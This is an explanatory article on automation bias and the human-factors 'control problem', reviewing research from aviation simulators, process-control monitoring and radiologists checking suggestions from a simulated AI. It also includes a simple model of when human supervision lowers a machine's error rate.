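# Automation bias and the control problem in algorithmic decision-making

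## What the control problem is and how automation bias fits into it

Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It is part of the control problem, which arises when a person supervises a machine that is usually right. For example, a program in an accounts office marks each incoming invoice "pay" or "query", and a clerk confirms or changes the mark. In her first week she compares every invoice with the order and the delivery note, and finds that the program is right nearly every time. She is as diligent as her colleagues, but her checks find so few errors that by the third month she confirms forty invoices an hour and opens the file only when something seems odd. When the program marks a forged invoice "pay", she confirms it without opening the file, where she would have seen that the delivery note was missing.

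In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use "the control problem" to name the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to grow "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident" towards its output. In writing about superintelligence, the same phrase means the problem of keeping a machine far more capable than people under human control. The machine that Zerilli and colleagues have in mind need only be good enough for people to stop checking it, though it must still make some errors for them to miss. A plainly bad machine does not cause the problem, because its supervisors stay alert. "Diffident" covers a case that the other two adjectives miss, in which a clerk checks the output and suspects an error but does not dare to overrule the program.

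The paper was meant to bring an old finding to the field of machine learning. Researchers in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies people at work with machines, had known about the problem for decades from cockpits and control rooms, but people who wrote about machine learning had paid it little attention. The older research also made Zerilli and colleagues pessimistic, because experts seem to succumb as readily as novices, and training does little to protect either.

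### From a tracking screen to the "ironies of automation"

By their account, the first statements of the problem are a 1979 article by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel and a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. In an earlier technical report with the same title as the article, *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) asked whether a pilot notices a fault sooner when flying the aircraft or when watching an autopilot fly it. Two earlier experimenters had disagreed. Young had found that watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to notice a change in the system. Ephrath, using a simulated landing, had found that watchers did better, which he attributed to the heavier workload of steering.

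In a study by Wickens and Kessel, five students in flight training followed a moving target on a small screen with a cursor. In some trials they steered the cursor by hand, and in others they watched a simulated autopilot tuned to be about as accurate as they were. At random intervals the computer changed how the cursor responded to the control, and the students squeezed a trigger when they noticed. All five responded more slowly when watching, but no less accurately. With no other task to do, they caught on average about 69% of the changes when watching and 48% when steering, based on the individual scores in the report. Part of that gap came from a greater readiness to squeeze the trigger, and on a measure that corrects for this the watchers' advantage was slight. Wickens and Kessel judged manual control generally superior because watching made detection much slower and only a little more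 accurate. Watchers had to rely on the screen alone, without feeling their own hand compensate for the change.

This experiment supports the control problem less strongly than its place in the history suggests, because it shows only delay, in only five people. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and, at least in training, included four to six failures, so the students had good reason to expect the next one and were unlikely to grow complacent.

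Wiener and Curry (1980) brought reliability into the argument in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum that drew on accident reports, incident reports and interviews with crews. They reasoned that operators of very unreliable equipment expect malfunctions and become adept at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment have little to detect. An intermediate level could be "quite insidious", because it gives an impression of high reliability and leaves the operator unready for a failure. They offered this as plausible and did not test it, but their cases are suggestive. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged or respond to an altitude chime that the cockpit recorder picked up, and they flew a sound aircraft into the ground on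 a clear night. A flight training manager wrote that above-average first officers, after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, showed "inactivity or complacency" when they went back to the older Boeing 707. His airline doubled their enroute training time.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the control problem its lasting statement. It draws mainly on process plants, where operators monitor chemical or power-generating equipment. A designer who thinks the operator unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left to monitor the automated system and do an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. So the more advanced the system, the more may depend on the person the designer wanted to remove. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which applies the same criticism to the field of human factors, uses Bainbridge's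 idea of an irony as a solution that expands the problem it was meant to remove.

The paper's central argument is that the monitor has "an impossible task". If someone can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge from a distance whether its decisions look acceptable. But the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, so it is unclear by what standard the person's view should prevail when the two disagree.

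The argument is strong against supervision in which the person repeats the machine's calculation more slowly and less well. It is weaker where the person has evidence that the machine lacks, as when the clerk can telephone the supplier. She might do worse than the program over a thousand invoices and still catch several of its mistakes, as long as the two err on different invoices. Bainbridge herself thought detailed checking would be possible if the computer made its decisions by methods and at a speed that the operator could follow, even when a less legible method would be technically more efficient.

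### Four difficulties in one

Zerilli and colleagues divide the supervisor's difficulties into four problems: capacity, attentional, attitudinal and currency. They find most of these already described by Bainbridge. The distinction is useful because solving one problem may not solve the others.

The capacity problem is the impossible task described earlier, in which the person cannot follow the machine. Zerilli and colleagues give the clear example of high-frequency trading, taken from *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012). While a trader diagnoses a faulty program, the program may make many more trades, and other parties may already have exploited the fault. Slowing everything down would not always help, because even a proficient software technician would struggle to explain why a neural network, which learns its own rules from data,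 gave a particular output.

People would struggle to stay attentive even if the machine were simple and slow. Bainbridge drew on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, in which people watched for rare signals, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Later work has confirmed that attention declines, though not always the half-hour figure; *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) ranks this decline among the most robust findings in attention research. Plant managers had long tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the readings at intervals, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm monitors the readings better, but someone must then notice when the alarm is broken.

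The problem of attitude is that operators come to assume the system will not fail and so stop looking for failures. Bainbridge touched on this only briefly, but it has since become the main subject of research. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A shortage of attention could explain this, but Zerilli and colleagues argue that people let the other tasks draw them away only because they believe the machine can be left alone, and that the effect does not occur with a machine they think unreliable. Lightening the supervisor's workload should help a good deal if the cause is limited attention, but not if it is trust in the machine, because a supervisor with time to spare will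 still not check. The evidence on unreliable machines favours the second explanation, though it hardly rules out that both causes are at work.

Currency means keeping a skill in practice. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. An operator who has only watched for years and must suddenly take over tends to overshoot and correct, and cannot tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness. They also don't know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

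*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) supports Bainbridge on the value of practice. In its experiment with eighteen people, controllers detected changes faster and more accurately than monitors, a cleaner result than the one from five students. People who had first controlled the system were also better at monitoring it afterwards, while practice at monitoring did not improve later control. This fits a worry Bainbridge had reported, that the first supervisors of an automated plant are its former manual operators, who rely on skills the next generation will never acquire. A trial of human supervision in the first years after automation may therefore show better results than later supervisors will achieve.

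The difficulties also make each other worse. A clerk who cannot see how the program reaches its marks has more reason to defer to it, and the longer she defers, the less practice she gets at judging invoices herself.

### Complacency and bias, omission and commission

Automation complacency and automation bias both belong mainly to the difficulty of attitude, and people often use the terms interchangeably. A complacent supervisor checks the machine less often than its failure rate warrants, while a biased supervisor gives the machine's output too much weight against other evidence. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, class the consequences of both as "misuse", meaning over-reliance that leads to monitoring failures or skewed decisions.

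Calling a supervisor complacent implies a standard for how often they should have checked the machine. Nobody should check constantly if the machine fails once a year and there is other work to do. A supervisor who checks at a sensible rate can still miss a failure between checks, and it would be unfair to call them complacent. A missed failure therefore proves very little about the supervisor unless we know how often they should have checked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. One way to meet this objection is to first work out how often an ideal supervisor would check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Measured against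 that ideal, participants in earlier experiments who had worked with constantly and highly reliable automation did spread their attention less efficiently.

Over-reliance leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Wiener and Curry report an aircraft whose altitude preselect, a device that levels the aircraft at a chosen height, malfunctioned during a descent. The pilots did not notice and went well below the height they wanted. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without checking the evidence available. A Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver when its stall warning began to shake the control column. The airspeed and pitch were normal, but the crew believed the warning, abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, causing severe damage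 and some injuries. A commission error can still be a reasonable decision. Wiener and Curry do not condemn the crew, since they had a split second to decide and probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect the two pairs of terms. They treat wrong advice from a machine as the trigger for automation bias, and a failure to give advice as the test of complacency. This rule of thumb works well, but the clerk's case shows its limits. She made a commission error when she followed a wrong recommendation and confirmed the forged invoice, but she did so because she had stopped opening files.

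### What the system leaves for the person to do

The room for such errors depends on the person's role. The clerk works in a mixed-initiative system, in which a person and a machine both contribute to a decision. Here the program makes a recommendation and she decides whether to follow it. Nothing goes out until she acts, so she can check every invoice, but she may end up clicking to approve them without checking.

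Suppose the office changes the program so that it pays invoices by itself, while the clerk watches a list and can stop any payment within the hour. This is a supervised autonomous system, in which a payment goes through unless she stops it. To prevent a bad payment, she has to notice it, understand what is wrong and step in in time. In the records, an hour when she wasn't paying attention looks the same as an hour when nothing went wrong. The driver of a car that steers and brakes by itself is in the same position, but has only seconds to step in.

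In a fully autonomous system, the payments take effect without anyone reviewing each one. People still choose which invoices the program may handle, audit a sample of its decisions and answer suppliers who complain. No one supervises individual invoices, so no one can become complacent about them, though an auditor who has found no errors for two years may become complacent in much the same way. These categories describe what people actually do, even if the procedure manual says otherwise. If the clerk confirms everything, her office is running a fully autonomous system.

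Wiener and Curry pointed out that the roles can also be reversed, with the person in control and the machine monitoring. The ground proximity warning, mandatory on American airliners from 1974, works this way, and they credit it with a dramatic reduction in crashes into terrain. A machine does not get bored, but it raises false alarms, which pilots resented, and people can ignore the true ones. One captain overrode three correct proximity alerts as he came in to land, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the reference speed and overran the far end.

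### When supervision lowers the error rate

That captain's mistake belongs in any account of what a supervisor is worth, because a person who can correct a machine can also spoil its correct work. A small model shows how the two effects balance. Suppose a decision has only two options, such as "pay" and "query", so that whoever reverses a wrong output lands on the right one. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Then:

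final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the rate of machine errors that the supervisor misses, and the second is the rate of false overrides. Without a supervisor, the error rate would be e. Supervision therefore helps only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f, that is, if the supervisor corrects more outputs than they wrongly override.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program misjudges 5% of invoices, and that the clerk catches half of its errors but wrongly reverses 2% of its correct marks. Out of 1,000 invoices, the program gets 50 wrong. She corrects 25 of these but introduces 19 new errors among the 950 it got right. The final error rate is 4.4%, a little better than the program alone. Now suppose a better program misjudges only 1% of invoices, and the clerk catches 30% of its errors but still wrongly reverses 2% of its correct marks. She corrects 3 of its 10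 errors but introduces about 20 new ones. The final error rate is about 2.7%, nearly three times the program's own. Even if she caught all 10 errors, her wrong reversals would keep the rate at about 2%, still above the program's 1%.

The model gives all mistakes equal weight, but their costs often differ. Paying a forger may cost far more than sending a query to an honest supplier. In the second example, supervision would be worth having after all if each error the clerk prevents cost more than about 6.6 times as much as each one she adds. She also cannot choose c and f separately, because a clerk who becomes more suspicious will usually catch more errors but also reverse more good marks. And an office seldom knows either figure, because the errors that nobody catches do not appear in its books.

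The two examples also use different values of c, 50% for the weaker program and 30% for the better one, because c tends to fall as e falls. This is the paradox of the control problem: the fewer errors a machine makes, the smaller the share of them that its supervisor catches. Zerilli and colleagues cite research from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial process control for this pattern, and experiments in simulated cockpits later measured the errors that it produces. Suppose the office replaces the program that errs on 5% of invoices with one that errs on 2.5%, and the clerk is so impressed that she stops checking altogether. In every 1,000 invoices, 25 of the program's errors get past her, the same number as before. She no longer spoils any good marks, so the total falls from 44 mistakes to 25. But the office now has no protection beyond the program's own accuracy, though it may well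 believe that a person is still checking.

A better machine can still be an improvement even with a complacent supervisor, because the errors that slip through can never outnumber the errors the machine makes. For that reason, Zerilli and colleagues argue that complacency matters little once a machine is significantly better than a human expert. Until then, they advise against relying on such tools for high-stakes decisions, except in special circumstances, and prefer to divide the decision so that the person and the machine handle separate parts. Bainbridge considered a cruder remedy, making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, but rejected it because they would stop trusting the system. She concluded instead that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

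## Simulated cockpits: how automation bias was first measured

Experimenters who plant errors can count the ones people miss, which an accounts office cannot do. In the 1990s two American research groups gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated system, made the system fail at set moments and recorded who noticed. One group, centered on the Catholic University of America in Washington, studied people who monitored an automated system for failures. The other, at the University of Illinois at Chicago and NASA's Ames Research Center, coined the term "automation bias" and studied people who took advice from a computer.

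### What an imperfect aid gains and loses

The clearest measurement comes from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies. In one of them, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep two moving symbols aligned with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events over the eight flights. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

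Half the students had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended a button. It stayed silent at six events that needed a response, and at another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The aid was therefore 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its advice. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The other students faced the same events with no aid.

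The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one. General carelessness cannot explain the missed events, because the unaided students had the same gauges and caught almost every event. Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68.

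Whether the aid helped overall depends on how serious a mistake is when the aid fails. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students 71.85, a gain of about 11.2. Subtracting these figures from the average totals gives 5.64 correct responses for the aided students and 11.83 for the unaided on the 12 events where the aid failed, a loss of about 6.2. If every event matters equally, the aid produced a net gain of about five correct responses. If a mistake on one of the 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88, the aid did net harm.

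The experiment gave no reason to weigh them differently, because the aid failed on the same kinds of event that it usually got right. Outside the laboratory, an aid is more likely to fail in circumstances its designers did not foresee, and some of those failures could easily deserve a weight above 1.8. The figure is also rough, because Skitka counted any button press on the six unannounced events as noticing, even the wrong button, whereas an ordinary event needed the correct one. That is probably why the unaided students scored 97% on the unannounced events and only about 82% on the ordinary ones.

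By the same numbers, the students made the aid barely more accurate, even though they had perfect gauges and nothing else to supervise. Someone who did exactly what the aid recommended would have scored 88, and the aided students scored 88.67. They corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 failures but lost about 5 of the 88 events on which it was right. In terms of the formula for supervision given earlier, they caught 47% of the machine's errors and spoiled 5.6% of its correct outputs, which lowered the error rate from 12% to 11.3%. Many of the spoiled events were probably slips or slow reactions rather than deliberate overrides.

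The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct advice about 82% of the time. They relied on it anyway, although all of them correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. A better predictor of error was how strongly students agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong directives (0.66). According to the table of correlations, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave bad advice made fewer errors, but the accompanying text describes the opposite relationship. The students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have described a habit they had fallen into as a belief.

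### Steady reliability and rare failures

The students in that study had an aid whose reliability never changed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already found that constant reliability is itself a danger. Their participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system detected and corrected engine faults. Participants had to step in whenever the system missed one. For one group, the system's reliability stayed constant, at 87.5% for some people and about 56% for others. For the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

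People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while people whose automation varied in reliability detected 82%. Average reliability was the same in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. The difference took about twenty minutes to appear, which fits the idea that people stop watching a system once they have learned what to expect from it. When a system's reliability keeps changing, they cannot form a stable expectation.

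When participants had only the monitoring to do, they caught nearly every failure, whether reliability varied or not. The failures were therefore easy to see and people had the skill to detect them, but having other work made them miss more. This result also qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring, at least for sessions as short as these. But Parasuraman and colleagues exposed participants to frequent failures. Even the more reliable system missed one fault in eight, whereas an airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular piece of automation fail.

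Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to that situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. In a similar simulation, the automation failed once in a half-hour session. People who also had to fly and manage fuel were worse at catching the failure than people who only monitored, and they did worse when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. This result is hard to dismiss as an artifact of high failure rates in the laboratory. If anything, such an experiment overestimates how well people supervise automation, since volunteers for a monitoring study expect something to happen before it ends.

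### Not looking, not believing, and not taking in

Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competition for attention, and they explained automation bias largely in the same way. People who only monitored had near-perfect detection, which is good evidence that attention matters. This explanation fits the students in Skitka's study less well. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not. They also found the session as difficult as the unaided students did. The gain in tracking may have been too small to show up in noisy scores, or the students may have used the attention to read the aid's messages.

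Inattention also explains missing an event more easily than it explains obeying a wrong directive. A person who misses a gauge change that the aid didn't announce has not looked at the gauge in time, but one who presses a button on the aid's advice while the gauge reads normal may not have looked, or may have looked and believed the aid instead.

To separate these possibilities, Skitka told participants what both the computer and the gauges showed, so they did not have to check. She asked 70 students to imagine piloting a twin-engine aircraft when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer indicates a fire in the first engine, but the gauges show that the first is normal and the second is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale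 from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most people followed whichever source was more reliable. The averages were also close to zero when 69 students imagined an overheating car and 61 imagined a nuclear reactor. She concluded that people follow wrong directives because they fail to check, rather than because they check and then discount what they find.

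That inference goes further than the evidence. A student who correctly compares two printed percentages at a desk, with nothing else to do, might still give too much weight to a flashing message in a busy cockpit. In a later flight simulation, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) traced commission errors partly to a failure to take information into account and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement.

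In the imagined cases, when one source called for action and the other for doing nothing, people tended to follow the one that called for action. In the reactor story, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the flight experiments, the aid generally told people to do something while the gauges implied that they should do nothing, or something else. Some of the 3.92 wrong directives that students followed may therefore reflect a readiness to act rather than special deference to computers.

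Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured more directly what people had checked. They used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule in which each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the log recorded exactly which readings someone had opened before accepting a diagnosis. The participants were engineering students, who trained for a full session and had to pass a test before the experiment began. While supervising the system, they also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a connection signal.

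In the first experiment, an aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed, as the inattention account would predict. The other 11 had opened every one and still sent the wrong repair order, even though the readings on their screens contradicted the diagnosis.

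Students who rejected the false diagnosis spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who accepted it had kept clicking through the checks without taking in what they saw, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

They tested this with 88 more students, stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had been. Eleven accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the evidence. One had opened it all and could report the contradiction, but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly say why. The remaining four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis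 implied, when it had been much lower.

Four people is a small number, and the questions tested memory as well as perception. Four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis also failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The students who falsely remembered a normal flow may never have taken the number in, or the diagnosis may have affected how they read it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found something similar in *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots in a flight simulator. Some pilots "remembered" cues that would have confirmed a warning but had never appeared.

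Whichever explanation is right, outright discounting accounts for only one of those 11 errors, so Skitka seems to have been largely right to play it down. She did not anticipate that a person can go through every step of a check and still miss what it should reveal. This makes it harder to oversee the people doing the supervising. In the accounts office, a log might show that the clerk opened the file, the order and the delivery note for every invoice without proving that she had noticed anything.

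### What happened when researchers tried to prevent it

Skitka tested the most obvious safeguard, a second person, as on an airliner, and found that pairs of students missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong directives as students who flew alone. The study had 144 students, with one person in half the sessions and two in the other half. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped to watch the screen while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

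The multiplication task may have made the second person much less useful, since extra work makes people monitor badly. But real co-pilots have other work too. People also tend to try less hard in groups, as is well documented, and each member of a crew may leave the checking to the other as well as to the machine. A parallel study with professional pilots at NASA found that two-person crews still made these errors, though it had no solo pilots to compare them with.

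The same experiment tested the effect of different instructions. The experimenter told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and others that they must. The experimenter told a third group that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and explained two kinds of error they make. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

| What the students learned in training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
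|---|---|
| They could check the directives | 3.84 |
| They must check the directives | 3.31 |
| People over-rely on aids, in these two ways | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a reliable difference. Students who received it followed about a third fewer wrong directives. The difference between "could" and "must" was too small to rule out chance, and the word "Verify" had no detectable effect. That prompt appeared beside every directive, right or wrong, so it gave no indication of which ones to check, and it is not surprising that people learned to ignore it. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. That makes sense for the prompt, which could appear only when the aid announced something, but it is discouraging for the training, in which students were told to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent.

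Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the literature up to 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The table supports this conclusion but suggests it is slightly too severe. Students who understood the problem still followed more than two wrong directives in six, which would be unacceptable in a cockpit, but they followed fewer than any other group after a briefing that took very little effort.

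Experiencing a failure seems to work better than being warned about one. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, all the students knew that the aid could be wrong, but half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid failed again later, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, and they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group.

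The students who had never seen a failure were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. If complacency grew steadily with each success, they should have been more likely to accept it after 20. Perhaps most of the growth happens very early, or two hours are too short to show it. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory has to fit into hours what takes months or years at work. For the same reason, the study can't show whether an early failure would still protect an operator a year later.

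Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the necessary repairs, and one that carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed them. Students with the most automated aid worked fastest and logged the carbon dioxide most reliably, but they skipped more of the laborious checks that the most complex faults required and lost some of their skill at stabilising the system by hand. They were no more likely than the others to accept the false diagnosis. Automating less may therefore preserve operators' skills without making them better at catching the aid's mistakes.

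Experiments on accountability had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, students made fewer errors of both kinds when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier and colleagues tried a similar approach with professional pilots, it had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they interacted with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

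One explanation is that pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's request adds little, while students start with nothing at stake and have more room to change. It may also be that careful pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case feeling accountable does not cause the checking. Mosier and colleagues found the link between the two only when they went back over the data, so it cannot show whether one causes the other. The comparison does suggest that a remedy that works on students may fail on the professionals it is meant for, and most of the evidence on remedies in this early work comes from students.

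### Whether a bad machine keeps people alert

If Zerilli and colleagues are right that people stay alert when supervising a plainly bad machine, the control problem arises only above a certain level of machine performance, and a crude system with a human check is safer than it looks.

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) looked for that boundary by varying the automation's reliability in a multi-task flight simulation, but found no level low enough to eliminate the complacency effect. Similarly, the students in Skitka's study believed that their aid was wrong almost one time in five but still followed most of its bad advice, so expecting a machine to make errors is not enough to make people check it.

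In the German experiment, by contrast, an early failure made people markedly more careful. The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments differed in whether people found out that the machine had failed. In the life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so anyone who trusted a false diagnosis soon found out. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that nobody had noticed returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student could miss several failures and still think the aid had worked well. None of the experiments set out to test this explanation, but it would account for why some people stay complacent with a machine that fails often.

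If it is correct, the claim by Zerilli and colleagues needs a condition. Supervisors stay alert to a bad machine only if they learn about its failures. Suppose the program in the accounts office wrongly approves one invoice in ten, but complaints and fraud reports go to a different department. The clerk has no more reason to be suspicious than if the program were always right. This evidence does not refute the weaker claim that people catch a smaller share of errors as a machine improves, because that claim does not depend on there being a lower boundary.

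### Is complacency only a label?

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents and human error, disputes the assumption made so far that complacency is a real condition that can explain why someone missed a failure. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a "folk model", a familiar word that sounds like an explanation but does not break the behaviour down into anything more specific. An investigator finds that a pilot did not notice a fault, attributes this to complacency, and then cites the failure to notice as evidence of complacency. No observation could prove such an account wrong, and it is easily applied to one accident after another. Moray and Inagaki objected that the word blames the operator, and Dekker and Hollnagel add that it does not describe what the operator was doing.

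Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the wider criticism of such concepts in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that researchers can measure these states separately from the performance they are meant to explain, and can therefore test claims about them.

For complacency, the best support for this reply is the method Manzey and colleagues used. They analysed the task to establish which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many of these the person opened. They could therefore identify someone as complacent even while the aid was working perfectly and no error had occurred. They could also find that complacency did not explain an error. This often happened in their first experiment, where 11 of the 18 students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings.

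Dekker might answer that the researchers' next step proves his point. When too little checking could not explain the errors, they proposed that the students had checked the readings without taking them in, and a theory that can explain errors after both incomplete and complete checking is in danger of explaining anything. The support for the new idea is thin but not circular, because the researchers treated it as a hypothesis, said what it predicted and ran a second experiment that could have counted against it. The students who accepted the false diagnosis might have reported the contradictory readings correctly, but most of those who had opened the readings could not.

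The objection applies much more strongly to accident reports than to these experiments. After a crash, investigators usually know that the crew missed something. They seldom know how often the crew had been checking, or whether anyone looked at the right instrument and failed to take in what it showed. Without that information, calling the crew complacent only repeats that they missed something and doesn't explain why.

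## Doctors who are given an AI's diagnosis

Most of the people in the cockpit experiments were students, who knew too little to check the aid's advice well. Doctors who use a diagnostic AI have trained for years to make the same diagnoses themselves. If expertise protects any supervisors from automation bias, it should protect these doctors, though Zerilli and colleagues doubted that it does.

### Twenty-seven radiologists and a simulated AI

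Much of the recent discussion starts from an experiment that Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. Low categories mean that the breast looks normal or the finding looks benign, and high categories mean that the finding may be cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed that it came from an AI, but the AI was simulated and the researchers controlled which suggestions were right. The interface also displayed a heatmap over the image, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

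The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied score out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

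The last column is calculated from the two before it. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 28. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did about as well as the fake AI they were checking, and the other two groups did worse. They missed most of its errors and also chose a different category in about a fifth of the cases it got right. Some of those differences may be ordinary disagreement, since radiologists often differ by one category on the same image.

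Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias in these cases, compared with 1.2 for very experienced readers. In a screening programme, such errors send healthy women for further tests. Skitka found a similar readiness to act in her imagined emergencies.

The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can adopt a wrong category that they would probably have avoided without the suggestion, but not how often this happens in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) objects that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of any system in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. It is hard to say whether these differences made the radiologists more or less likely to adopt a wrong category. Radiologists who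 know that a patient is waiting may check more carefully, but a system that errs once in several hundred images gives them much less reason to check. The researchers also chose where to plant the errors. A real system's errors may fall mostly on subtle images, where the radiologist was likely to go wrong anyway, or on images that any radiologist would have read correctly.

Another limitation is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the two effects cannot be separated in this study.

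In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The additional misses with the AI are omission errors, and the comparison isolates the harm because the same people read the same images both ways. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers fixed their eyes on these cancers less often and for less time. At least part of the failure therefore came from not looking, unlike the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the life-support experiment. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal, since the study was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors.

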